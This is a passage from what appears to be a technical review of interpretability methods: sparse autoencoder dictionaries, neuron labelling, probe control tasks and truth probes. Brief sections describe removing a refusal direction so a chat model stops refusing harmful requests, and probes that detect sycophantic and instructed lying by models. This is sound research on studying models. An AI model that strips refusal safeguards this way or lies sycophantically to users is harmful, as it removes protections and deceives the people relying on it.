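Their practical advice is to choose the width that suits the task. A claim about a feature is then relative to a width, and another width can reverse it. In *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs*, Hatua, Cano and Subudhi (2026) tried to make models forget invented authors by suppressing the latents most specific to those authors. They divided the rise in the model's loss on text about the author by the rise on text it should remember. In GPT-2 Large, this ratio went from 1.08 with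 4,000 latents to 5.52 with 64,000. Someone with only the narrow dictionary might have concluded that the model can't lose one author without losing the others. In GPT-2 Small, the ratio fell slightly, from 2.34 to 2.03, so wider isn't always better.

### Concepts that take up several dimensions

A single direction is a poor fit for a cyclic concept like the day of the week, where Sunday comes right before Monday. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found that days, ages, temperatures and colours lie along curved structures, or manifolds, in the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. When they gradually moved an activation from the average for "Wednesday" to the average for "Thursday", the model's output changed smoothly, which suggests the model uses this structure.

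A dictionary can describe such a circle of days in several ways. A small, fixed group of latents can span the plane that contains the circle, with only their values changing from day to day. Bhalla and colleagues call this capture. In shattering, each latent covers its own stretch of the circle, and almost no two are active together. In dilution, many overlapping latents jointly represent the circle, and no small group of them is enough. All three can reconstruct the circle well. Even capture doesn't determine a unique set of directions, since many different sets span the same plane.

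They propose this as one reason dictionaries change with the seed, since different runs may find different but equally valid descriptions of the same shape. The artificial example in which SAEs kept dividing the same plane differently fits this idea. But the Llama experiments varied the SAE's type, width and sparsity, so they don't test it directly.

Those experiments mostly showed dilution. For each concept, the researchers added latents one at a time, choosing the one that explained most of the remaining variance. The explained variance kept rising well after the number of latents exceeded the number of dimensions that the concept occupies. When the concept was calendar years, most dictionaries had some latents that were active on years with a particular final digit and others that represented the decade. A researcher who found only a latent for years ending in 7 would badly misjudge how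 the model represents time.

If legal language has this kind of structure, perhaps running from plain to technical wording and from civil to criminal law, latent 4,217 covers only part of it, and the claim should be about a group of latents or the subspace they span. A researcher can't rely on similar decoder directions to find that group. For days, colours and temperatures, Bhalla and colleagues could tell which latents belonged together from how they were active together, but not from the cosine similarity of their decoder directions. Most comparisons between seeds match latents one by one on that similarity, so they could miss that two groups describe the same concept.

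### A theory with one correct dictionary

Peng and colleagues take the opposite starting point. They turn the linear representation hypothesis into a precise postulate,

f(x) = A z(x)

where f(x) is the model's vector for the input x. The M columns of A are directions that they call atoms, and z(x) lists how strongly each atom is present. The strengths can't be negative, and at most K of them are above zero for any input. The postulate also requires that, for some fixed γ > 0,

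‖A v‖ ≥ γ ‖v‖ for every v with at most 2K nonzero entries.

The difference between two K-sparse lists has at most 2K nonzero entries, so two different lists can never produce the same vector.

Their first theorem shows that this dictionary is unique if, for every choice of K atoms, some inputs use only those atoms, with strengths so varied that no finite collection of lower-dimensional slices contains them all. Then no other well-behaved dictionary of the same size can rebuild every vector exactly using K atoms per vector, and none of any size can do so with fewer than K. A smaller dictionary would need at least 2K atoms for some inputs.

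Richness is a lot to ask. The colours and shapes fail it, because no square is entirely red and entirely blue. The theorem then doesn't apply, and the dictionaries with six and nine latents can both be exact. Hierarchies fail it as well: if "cat" never occurs without "pet", no input uses "cat" alone. For a parent p and a child c, any λ ≥ 0 gives

z_p a_p + z_c a_c = (z_p + λ z_c) a_p + z_c (a_c − λ a_p)

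Both sides rebuild the same vector, and "cat" and "pet" are active on the same inputs in both, but the direction for "cat" differs. So in a hierarchy, the theory can support a claim about when a feature is active without supporting a claim about its direction.

Real dictionaries are smaller than M and reconstruct imperfectly, so Peng and colleagues prove a second result, the recovery principle. Let p_i be the share of inputs on which atom i is active, and T(m) the sum of these shares for all atoms outside the m most common. A dictionary with m latents, trained with the right K to nearly the lowest possible error, recovers every atom for which

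p_i ≥ C · T(m)

where C doesn't depend on m or M. The most common atoms therefore come first, and wider dictionaries add rarer ones. This version assumes that no atom almost always accompanies another, and a third theorem extends the result to when parents and children are active. The guarantee is loose. If an atom's frequency falls with the square of its rank, 10,000 latents are sure to recover only on the order of 100 atoms. The theory predicts that dictionaries of different sizes share latents, but it doesn't predict how many.

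### Testing the theory

Peng and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on two models that turn a whole text into one vector, Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B. They counted two latents as matching if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

The persistence of about 70% mentioned earlier, which fits the theory, comes from dictionaries with 4,096 latents, of which 32 could be active per text. The shares were 73% for Gemini and 69% for Nemotron. With 128 active latents, they were 59% and 64%, so the result depends somewhat on sparsity. Persistence was also lower in wider dictionaries, at 49% and 39% for 32,768 latents. At that width, two Gemini dictionaries with different seeds shared only 55% of their latents, compared with 87% at 4,096. More common latents were more likely to persist, as the theory predicts. The latents that didn't persist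 could reflect rare atoms that the dictionaries haven't recovered yet, which would be consistent with the theory, but they aren't evidence for it.

Dictionaries trained on different text should also share the atoms that occur often in both. Dictionaries trained on five text mixtures shared 26% to 59% of their atoms, depending on the pair. The directions found by principal component analysis, which doesn't use sparsity, never overlapped by more than 15%, so similar text alone is unlikely to explain the dictionaries' overlap. However, some pairs of mixtures had text in common, which probably raised the highest percentages.

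The most surprising prediction is that broad latents lost to splitting should come back. Peng and colleagues explain this with a model that has atoms for "pet", "cat" and "dog":

| Latents available | Directions the dictionary learns | Latent active on both cats and dogs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mostly "pet", with some "cat" and "dog" | The only latent |
| 2 | "pet" plus "cat"; "pet" plus "dog" | None |
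| 3 | "pet"; "cat"; "dog" | The "pet" latent |

Words beginning with "a" followed this pattern in the Gemini dictionaries. With 512 latents, one latent was active on about 88% or more of the words in each of four groups, those starting with "ab", "ah", "ap" and "as". With 2,048, the best latent for "a" still covered the "ah" words but only 24% to 39% of the other three groups, which had latents of their own. With 131,072, a single latent again covered at least 93% of every group. The drop in coverage at 2,048 disappeared when the researchers gave the smaller dictionaries as many active latents as the largest, so the splitting here seems to have come mainly from allowing too few active latents.

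That is hard to reconcile with what Chanin and colleagues found on a very similar spelling task, where changing the width or sparsity did not eliminate absorption. Chanin and colleagues studied activations inside language models, where Peng and colleagues have not yet tested their theory. The two groups also measured different things. A latent that covers 93% of the "ap" words still misses some, and the gap at "short" was this kind of exception.

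The other objections also have answers under the theory. The Einstein latent would be a "molecule", a mixture of atoms that separates once a dictionary has enough latents and can activate enough of them. Leask and colleagues instead expect wider dictionaries to contain more such mixtures. Running a meta-SAE on a very wide dictionary that allows many active latents would be a good test of the two predictions. Peng and colleagues argue that ordinary atoms can produce curved structures if their strengths vary together.

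If they are right, "the legal feature" is a meaningful phrase, but a latent found at a single width is only a candidate for that feature. Latent 4,217 would be a better candidate if it recurred in several wider dictionaries with enough active latents. It is uncertain how many active latents are enough, because nobody knows K for a real model.

### When the dictionary is stable but its activity isn't

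*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* studies when repeated training gives the same dictionary, and does not address whether that dictionary is true. It defines an SAE as identifiable if two independent runs with unlimited data give nearly the same dictionary and nearly the same codes, apart from the order and sign of the latents. A code is the list z of latent values for one input.

The same dictionary can allow different codes for the same activation. For example, a dictionary might contain the directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.89). The activation (1, 1) is the sum of the first two, each with value 1, and also the sum of the last two, each with a value of about 0.75. A Top-k SAE with k = 2 has the same loss either way, so two runs could share all four directions and still have no active latent in common on this input. The paper proves that such dictionaries exist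 for larger sparsity levels too.

The condition that rules this out resembles the requirement on A in the atomic theory. Take the latents active on either of two randomly drawn inputs. For any values z on those latents, the dictionary D must roughly preserve length:

(1 − δ) ‖z‖² ≤ ‖D z‖² ≤ (1 + δ) ‖z‖²

The four directions violate this, since they nearly cancel when scaled by 1, 1, −0.75 and −0.75. Identifiability also requires low reconstruction error, latents that occur in different enough combinations, and values that vary enough within each combination. After the paper was accepted, the researchers found a gap in the proof while rewriting it for the proof checker Lean, and had to strengthen the last assumption. Under all these conditions, the differences between two runs go to zero as the reconstruction error does. Unlike the atomic theory's richness condition, these requirements concern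 only combinations that occur in the data.

Ordinary SAEs are some way from this ideal. On Pythia-160M, Top-k dictionaries from different seeds had an average matched cosine of 0.81. But of all the latents active on an input in either run, only 40% were active in both, so the runs shared about 23 of the 40 latents active in each. Letting latents take negative values raised this overlap to 63%. Adding a penalty that pushed the dictionary towards preserving length lowered it to 53%, and a more powerful encoder gave the best reconstruction but an overlap of only 38%. The researchers suspect that the remaining problem comes from optimisation. For now, their theorem explains how codes can be unstable better than it predicts which SAE will have stable codes.

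They also argue that if two SAEs reveal different candidate mechanisms, the mechanisms can't both be correct. Bhalla and colleagues would disagree when the two SAEs describe the same subspace. The disagreement is over what counts as a unit, so a paper that calls latent 4,217 the model's own unit needs to state whether finding another set of latents that spans the same space would refute that claim.

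### Reading the neurons instead

One way to avoid these problems is to study the model's neurons, the individual units in its feedforward layers, instead of training a dictionary. The model's training fixes its neurons, so the researcher has no seed, width or sparsity to choose. Most of the field gave up on neurons because each one seemed to respond to unrelated things.

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay by Cammarata from the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that this was a mistake. Cammarata treats the strongly positive and strongly negative ends of a neuron's output, called poles, separately. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles had one main job and another 7% had two related ones. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. Cammarata credits the change to better tools and newer models, but says the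 percentages also depend on what counts as one job and how many weak activations are included. For example, one neuron activates strongly on text about the Titanic and weakly on text about other voyages and steam engines.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a second Goodfire study, reports experiments on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the model's expert layers on each pass raised its loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had either one role or one that mattered far more than the rest, though some responded to several unrelated things. Given a written description of a neuron, a language model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. In a harder test, it had to predict a neuron's activity token by token. Using these predictions in place of the removed neuron's activity undid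 73% of the reversible damage caused by removing it. Random text is an easy comparison, so the second result is stronger evidence that the descriptions are precise.

Soon afterwards, testingthewaters (2026) replied in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that everything depends on the prompts and documents behind these results, and asked what they were. Interpretability is partly meant to anticipate behaviour in unfamiliar situations, so good descriptions on familiar text prove little. The post suggests testing on gibberish, jailbreaks, system prompts and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself. It reports no experiments, so it doesn't show that the neuron results fail on such text. But Tigges and colleagues themselves describe a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes. In a corpus with few tornadoes, it would seem to respond only to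 Colorado.

A claim about a neuron therefore leaves the dictionary slot of R empty, though the data slot matters as much as before. The neuron is part of the model, whereas a latent may not be. But the neuron may not be *the* legal feature, because the model may spread legal language over hundreds of neurons. A researcher who selects the most active neurons on American court opinions may get a different set from one who uses Spanish contracts.

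## How does the choice of text change what a dictionary shows?

The text used to train a dictionary influences which latents exist, and the evaluation corpus influences what a researcher sees when examining them. Either can make a concept look absent from a model that represents it, or make a latent look simpler than it is.

### A refusal latent that web text didn't produce

Chat models refuse many harmful requests, and a single direction in their activations strongly influences whether they do. Researchers find this direction by subtracting the average activation on harmless instructions from the average on harmful ones. In 2024, interpretability researchers tested whether an SAE could express this refusal direction with a few latents. They trained two SAEs on a middle layer of Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chat model. One was trained on the Pile and the other on LmSys-Chat-1M, a collection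 of conversations with chatbots. Each had 32,768 latents and 400 million training tokens, and all other settings were also the same.

The two dictionaries were about equally good by the usual measures. Each explained about 81% of the variance on its own kind of text and 74% to 75% on the other kind. But more than 32 latents from the web dictionary were needed to approximate the refusal direction better than a single latent from the chat dictionary did. The chat dictionary's most important latent for this purpose was active at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal would start. The web dictionary's top two were active mostly at the end of chatbot replies and on line breaks, often in text about chemistry.

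The researchers then found the latent in each dictionary that was closest to the refusal direction. They removed each latent's direction from the model's activations while the model responded to 100 harmful requests. Removing the chat dictionary's latent prevented more refusals than removing the web dictionary's, and slightly more than removing the refusal direction itself.

Someone with only the web dictionary might have concluded that the model has no compact representation of refusal. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against this inference, because the layer, dictionary size, sparsity penalty or dataset may be wrong. Here, the web dictionary probably missed the representation because harmful requests are rare in web text, so a latent for them would hardly reduce the training loss. This fits Peng and colleagues' prediction that dictionaries recover common features first. A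 wider web dictionary might have found the latent too, but nobody tried one. The researchers also trained only one SAE per dataset, so the seed could explain part of the gap.

They also trained SAEs on the base model, the version of Qwen before chat training. An SAE trained on the base model's activations for chat text reconstructed the refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model's activations for the Pile. For this concept, the choice of text mattered more than the choice of model.

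### Other text, other latents

*SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching* measures the effect on whole dictionaries. It compares Top-k SAEs with 12,288 latents, trained on one layer of GPT-2 with the same seed but different text. 29% of latents matched between SAEs trained on the Pile and RedPajama, two broad text collections. Only 6% matched between SAEs trained on RedPajama and TinyStories, a set of simple synthetic stories. About 55% matched when only the seed changed.

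About 45% of latents fail to match even on identical text, so the change of text can't account for all of the 71% that fail to match between the Pile and RedPajama. These figures come from a single small model. Peng and colleagues found 26% to 59% sharing between their text mixtures, compared with 29% here.

Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *FaithfulSAE*, suggest training an SAE only on text that the model itself generates, starting from just the start-of-text token. They are concerned that text unfamiliar to the model leads an SAE to learn latents that reflect the dataset more than the model.

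One study compared text that two Pythia models wrote themselves with three sets of instructions and responses, which these models had not been trained to handle. It trained each dictionary with two seeds and counted the latents that matched between seeds with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. On Pythia-2.8B, 29% matched with self-written text, compared with 13% to 22% for the instruction sets. On Pythia-1.4B, 71% matched with self-written text and with two of the three instruction sets. In five other models, self-written text always gave fewer matches than the Pile, and in four of them it also gave fewer than FineWeb, a large web collection.

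SAEs trained on self-written text did better on some other tests. Probes trained on their reconstructed activations were the most accurate in 12 of 18 comparisons. In five of seven models, these SAEs also had fewer "fake features", which Cho and colleagues define as latents that are active on more than 10% of random token sequences. But a model that writes without a prompt will produce mostly common kinds of text. It may seldom write a harmful request or a patent claim, so a dictionary trained on its text could miss the same rare concepts as one trained on web text.

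### How much text is enough

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, varied the amount of training text. They trained standard, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs on activations from Gemma-2-2B, Pythia-160M and Qwen3-8B, using text from FineWeb. BatchTopK keeps the largest latent values across a batch of tokens instead of a fixed number per token, JumpReLU sets values below a learned threshold to zero, and Matryoshka trains nested dictionaries of several sizes together. For each setting, they compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million activations with a reference SAE trained on 500 million.

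The SAEs needed little training data to reconstruct activations well. The researchers put the reconstructed activations back into the model and measured how well it still predicted the next token, on a scale where 1 is the original model and 0 is the model with those activations set to zero. A BatchTopK SAE with 16,384 latents on Gemma scored 0.979 after training on 5 million activations, 0.985 after 25 million and 0.987 after 500 million. Other tests showed no common trend. Absorption got worse with more data in Gemma's standard SAEs, and success at making the model forget a subject varied erratically.

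Ghosh and colleagues counted recurring latents by matching each dictionary to the reference with the strict rule that Paulo and Belrose used. Under this rule, matching by encoder and matching by decoder must give a latent the same partner, and both cosine similarities must be above 0.7.

| Model | SAE type | 5 million | 25 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 2% | 17% | 29% |
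| Gemma-2-2B | Standard | 28% | 41% | 47% |
| Qwen3-8B | BatchTopK | 1% | 9% | 18% |
| Qwen3-8B | Standard | 19% | 25% | 30% |
| Pythia-160M | BatchTopK | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| Pythia-160M | Standard | 24% | 29% | 32% |

A Gemma dictionary could preserve almost all of the model's predictions while sharing only 2% of its latents with the reference. Under a looser rule, which only requires the encoder and decoder to agree on a latent's partner, 67% of latents in the same dictionary have a match. But in a standard Gemma SAE, this rule paired a latent for medical topics with a latent for mathematical expressions and code.

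It's hard to tell how far these shares are from the highest we could expect, because there was no second run with 500 million activations. Paulo and Belrose found that 30% to 42% of latents passed this rule between two fully trained Top-k dictionaries, so 29% may be close to the maximum for Gemma. The runs also seem to have started from the same weights. In two of the three example pairs the paper lists, the matched latents have the same index in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely otherwise. Shared starting weights would raise the match rate, and latents that training barely changed would count as reproduced.

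The paper says that the number of training steps was fixed and that each activation was used only once. These descriptions are hard to reconcile, because at its batch size of 2,048, 5 million activations fill about 2,400 batches, while 500 million fill about 244,000. If the small runs took fewer steps, some of the missing matches come from short training rather than a lack of text. This is plausible because directions in Liu's experiments kept converging long after reconstruction had levelled off.

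### Why good reconstruction isn't enough

Ghosh and colleagues also proved when less data should still lead to the same dictionary. Let R(θ) be the average loss of an SAE with parameters θ over all the activations that the text source could supply, and let R* be the lowest possible value. With enough data and successful optimisation, a small run and a large run both get close to R*. To conclude that their dictionaries are also close, one needs a further condition. For every distance ε > 0, there must be a penalty Δ(ε) > 0 such that

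R(θ) ≥ R* + Δ(ε)

for every dictionary that is at least ε away from the best one, ignoring the order of the latents. This is the identifiability condition. If it holds, a dictionary with nearly the lowest loss must have nearly the right directions, and the two runs converge as the data grow.

If some very different dictionary has the same loss, there is no such penalty and the argument fails. If the penalty exists but is tiny, the argument holds in theory, but a run would have to get extremely close to R* before its directions settled. Real SAEs seem to be in one of these two situations, since nearly all strict matches were lost when preserved predictions fell from 0.987 to 0.979. Reporting only reconstruction therefore doesn't show that any particular latent would reappear.

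The activations used to train an SAE also matter. Ghosh and colleagues compared random sampling with farthest-point sampling, which repeatedly adds the activation farthest from those already chosen. Random samples had the same distribution as the full stream. At 5 million activations on Gemma, the vectors in the farthest-point samples were 29% longer on average.

Random sampling gave better reconstruction, but farthest-point sampling gave better scores for automatic descriptions in 79% of comparisons. Part of that gain may come from sparsity rather than from more diverse data, because farthest-point sampling also left fewer latents active (51 per token instead of 80 in one BatchTopK setting), and sparser SAEs tended to get better description scores in these experiments. Comparing SAEs with the same number of active latents would test this.

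### The strongest examples can mislead

Once a dictionary is trained, most researchers interpret a latent by reading the passages that activate it most. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that this method can be badly misleading, because the top passages can share a different pattern in each dataset. They studied individual neurons in the final layer of BERT, an early language model, using one activation vector per sentence. The top sentences for neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs in a dataset of questions from the website Quora. In Wikipedia passages, they described events and began with a date. In novels, they were about characters taking something out of a pocket or briefcase. A researcher who looked at only one of these datasets would have found support for a confident label that was probably wrong.

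The researchers repeated this with 25 neurons and four corpora. Two people read each set of ten top sentences, and both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons and 82% of the sets for random directions, but in only 14% of the sets of randomly chosen sentences. On average, a neuron had about 2.5 distinct patterns across the four corpora.

Part of the explanation is that sentences from one corpus form a cluster in the activation space, with similar sentences close together. The top ten sentences in any direction come from the edge of the cluster, so they are likely to be near each other and share a theme. In another corpus, the sentences at the edge are different, and so is their theme. The readers also affected the results, since some found patterns much more readily than others.

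Bolukbasi and colleagues did find some directions with a consistent meaning. They checked whether a word became steadily more or less common as a neuron's activation rose. This was true of 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs in each corpus, and of 1.9% in all four. Although 1.9% is small, almost none would be expected by chance.

The activation values would often have been a warning. When the researchers compared a neuron's top ten sentences in two corpora, the ranges of activation overlapped only 38% of the time. In the other cases, every top sentence from one corpus activated the neuron less than every top sentence from the other. Readers can't see this difference in a list of sentences without activation values.

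SAE latents are less exposed to this illusion in one respect. Any corpus yields ten top sentences for a neuron, but a latent is zero on most text and may never be active on an unsuitable corpus. A latent can still have several uses, and a corpus may contain only one of them. Bhalla and colleagues add that when several latents jointly represent a concept, reading one alone may suggest no meaning or a false one.

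Drawing examples from varied text is only a partial solution. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) responds to the BERT result by using prompts from at least two parts of the Pile for each neuron it studies. It acknowledges that the illusion could return if a neuron reached its maximum activation in only one kind of text.

Automatic labelling starts from the same strongest or most typical examples, so it has the same problem. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) examines whether some latents have abnormal activation patterns that their automatic labels omit. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for finding such failures among 16,384 latents. In one kind of failure, the label leaves out a topic, domain or tone that the examples share. In another, the label describes a pattern even though the examples have no coherent one.

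Kim and colleagues have three language models describe each latent and treat agreement as a sign of reliability. Because the three models may share biases, the researchers also use three scoring methods. But if every description and score is based on the same corpus, they can all agree on a label that is correct only for that corpus. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) describes a useful complementary test, in which a language model writes new passages that fit the label and the researcher checks whether the latent is active on them. For latent 4,217 from the invented paper, new passages of patent law could reveal failures to activate that its strongest examples would never show.

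### A latent that works in only one domain

The evaluation corpus also matters when a researcher searches a dictionary for a concept. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) looked for latents that show whether a question is answerable. They used public SAEs with 131,000 latents for an instruction-tuned Gemma 2 model, and 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a dataset that pairs passages with questions they may or may not answer. They fitted a simple classifier to each latent's value on the last token and kept the best latents. For comparison, they trained linear probes on the whole activation.

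On new SQuAD questions, the best latents were about 80% accurate and the probes about 90%. Heindrich and colleagues then tested both on four other kinds of question without refitting them:

- For equations that might contain an undefined variable, several latents and the probe did well at layer 31, but much worse at layer 20.
- For IDK, which has questions in the style of SQuAD, a few of the latents matched the probe.
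- For questions about the age of a real or invented celebrity, a few latents did well at layer 31 and the probe did badly.
- For BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the latents did badly.

Outside SQuAD, neither method was reliably better, and the probes' accuracy varied a lot with the sample of SQuAD questions used to train them, even though the probes' directions were very similar. Adding more latents improved accuracy only on SQuAD.

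When the researchers searched each dataset separately, they found latents with over 80% accuracy for all of them. At layer 20, the dictionary contained good latents for BoolQ, equations and celebrities that the SQuAD search had missed because it used only one kind of question. Latents found by searching on BoolQ generally transferred even less well than those from SQuAD, perhaps because BoolQ's unanswerable examples all come from pairing a question with the wrong passage.

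Rewording the prompt is a much weaker test than changing the domain. Five different wordings of the SQuAD prompt made little difference to the latents or the probes. Someone who tested only these wordings could have called the answerability latent robust.

The main results also use each latent's value before the SAE's activation function, which sets low values to zero. When the search used values from after this function, many of the latents were inactive and it found fewer relevant ones. So some of these "answerability latents" carry information in values that the function sets to zero, and it would be wrong to say that such a latent "activates on answerable questions".

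### Four data ablations

Given these results, researchers should run ablation studies that change one use of text at a time. To test the claim that latent 4,217 represents legal language, they can first train a new dictionary on different text, such as court opinions instead of web pages, and look for a similar latent. They should also train a second dictionary on the original web pages with a new seed, to see how much the latents change when the text stays the same. If a dictionary trained on web pages has no legal latent, it is worth training one on legal text before concluding that the model doesn't represent legal language.

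The second is to change the amount of text, for instance by training on a tenth, a half and all of it. Each run should take the same number of steps, so that the effect of less text isn't confused with the effect of shorter training. Two runs on the full amount with different starting weights show the highest match rate to expect. If latent 4,217 appears only in the runs with the most text, researchers can report how much text was needed to learn it.

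The third ablation keeps the dictionary and changes the evaluation corpus. For latent 4,217, this means reading examples from contracts, court opinions, ordinary web pages and formal non-legal English, such as academic prose and official letters. The examples should include both weak and strong activations and show the activation values. A description written from one corpus should then be tested on how well it predicts the latent's activity on another. If the latent is as active on official letters as on contracts, it probably tracks formal English.

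The last test uses a held-out domain. The researcher might choose latent 4,217 and its activation threshold using American contracts, then measure its accuracy on Spanish court opinions without changing either. If it fails, searching the whole dictionary again on the Spanish text can help explain why. A different latent that works well there would suggest that the dictionary separates the two kinds of legal text, or that the first search picked the wrong latent. If no latent works but a probe on the full activations does, the information is in the model but the dictionary doesn't isolate it.

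## How much of a probe result belongs to the probe and its examples?

A flexible classifier can learn almost any labelling of its examples. A probe's high score may therefore come from the model's activations, the classifier's capacity to memorise, or a quirk of the examples.

### Reading a concept and using it

Even when a high score does come from the activations, it shows only that the concept can be read from them. As in the earlier refusal example, later layers may ignore that information. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested how far a probe and a model rely on the same latents. They took a published truth probe and applied it to Gemma-2-9B-Instruct while the model judged factual statements under instructions to deceive. For a probe with weights w and a dictionary with directions dᵢ and latent values zᵢ, the probe's score is roughly

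w · h ≈ Σᵢ zᵢ (w · dᵢ)

so latents with a large |w · dᵢ| can change it the most. The researchers ranked 16,384 latents by this number, and then by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to each latent. The top 100 of the two rankings had 12 latents in common. About 0.6 would be expected by chance, so there is a real connection, but a weak one.

Removing 16 latents that ranked high on both lists changed 13% of the model's answers. Removing 16 that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, and removing 16 random ones changed 1%. Part of the gap comes from ranking latents by direction alone, since a latent that is rarely active can't change many answers, however closely its direction matches the probe's. When the researchers also took activity into account, removing the 16 selected latents changed 17.6% of answers.

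Models can also differ in how much they use the information a probe can read. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports that a linear map could recover relations between a concept and its parent category in all four models studied, but in Qwen3 14B the directions it found only weakly influenced the words the model predicted. Showing that a model uses a direction requires an intervention, which involves further choices.

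### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe can also score well by memorising. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied probes that predict a word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. Most words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe could identify each word and output its memorised part of speech, even if the activations didn't represent grammar at all.

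To measure this, they built a control task. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it for all the word's occurrences. The only way to predict these tags is to recognise the word and memorise its tag. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

selectivity = accuracy on real labels − accuracy on control labels

| Probe | Real labels | Control labels | Selectivity |
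|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on real labels, but the large one can learn nearly any assignment of tags to words, so its 97.3% is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% versus 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 versus 26.0). The probe may be more accurate on the first layer only because words are easier to identify there.

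A control task needs some structure that a probe could memorise. If each passage got its own random label, no probe could predict the labels of new passages, and the control would always score at chance. A better control for the legal probe would give all passages from the same website one random label. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the probe is 95% accurate on real labels and 85% accurate on control labels for new passages from the same websites. Much of its accuracy on real labels could then come from recognising websites. A control accuracy of 55% would make this unlikely.

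*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a control of this kind. Its probes predict whether a hidden state taken from a model's written reasoning will lead to success when patched into another run. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position, which leaves only position to learn. AUROC is the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The real probes' AUROC was higher than this control's by an average of 0.284 on a Llama model and 0.263 on a Qwen model.

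*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to the original design of the control task. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task gives it only one tag. The best strategy for the control task is therefore pure memorisation, which makes it quite unlike the task it is supposed to match. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to encode the labels given the activations. This measure penalises complicated probes as well as errors, and the paper reports that it removes the need to tune the probe for selectivity.

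Selectivity guards against memorisation, but it can't show that the label means what the researcher intended. If all the legal passages contain "shall" and none of the others do, a probe that detects "shall" will easily beat a control with random labels. Barez and colleagues therefore claim too much when they write that high selectivity shows that the representation genuinely encodes the target property.

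### One vision model, two explanations

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) kept a model fixed and changed only the examples used to explain it. The model classifies photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They explained it using three methods and two collections of labelled photographs, ADE20k and Pascal.

The first method explains each of the model's predictions as a weighted sum of the concepts in the picture. For "hockey arena", the top concepts were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, and plaything and road with Pascal. For "corn field", they were field, plant, sky and streetlight with ADE20k, and tire, sky, dog, water and signboard with Pascal.

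The second method labels individual neurons. Of 123 neurons, 60 got very different labels from the two collections. Neuron 239, for example, was labeled a pool-table detector with ADE20k and a horse detector with Pascal. The researchers checked whether such neurons responded to both concepts, and found that the other collection's concept usually scored below the method's threshold for a match.

The third method fits a linear probe for each concept and uses its direction as the concept's vector. For 32 concepts that the probes could detect reasonably well in both collections, the vectors from the two collections had an average cosine similarity of about 0.08.

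Since the model never changed, all of these differences come from the examples and their labels. Some things are much more common in one collection than in another, such as dogs, which appear in 12% of Pascal pictures and 0.5% of ADE20k pictures. A method can also pick only from the concepts that someone has labelled. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using a collection that resembles the model's training data, but many different collections would fit that description for a language model trained on a large part of the internet.

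### Testing a truth probe on other kinds of truth

A probe that fails on new examples seems to show that the model has no general direction for the concept. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, show why this doesn't follow. They made datasets of true and false statements of five types: definitional ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. They added two datasets about lying:

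- In sycophantic lying, the model first answers a multiple-choice science question alone. It then sees the question again with the biography of an invented expert who prefers another answer, and switches to that answer. In the honest counterpart, the expert prefers the model's original answer.
- In expectation-inverted lying, the prompt asks the model to pretend to be dishonest. The user then expects false statements, so a true statement counts as the lie.

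The researchers trained logistic-regression probes on layer 33 of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, using the average activation over the tokens of each answer. Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on new examples from its own dataset. Probes trained on one of the five truth types also worked well on the other four, but they scored about 0.55 on the two lying datasets, close to chance. The probe for expectation-inverted lying scored about 0.28 on the truth types, so it tended to rank their examples backwards. The researchers had chosen the layer and the kind of probe for good transfer among the truth types, so the scores for that transfer are probably slightly too high.

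They then trained a single probe on all the datasets together, and it did about as well on each dataset as the best individual probe. So one direction does separate honest from dishonest statements in every dataset. The narrower probes missed it because other directions fit their examples at least as well. Failed transfer shows that a particular probe learned something too narrow. Researchers should at least train a probe on several domains together before concluding that no general direction exists.

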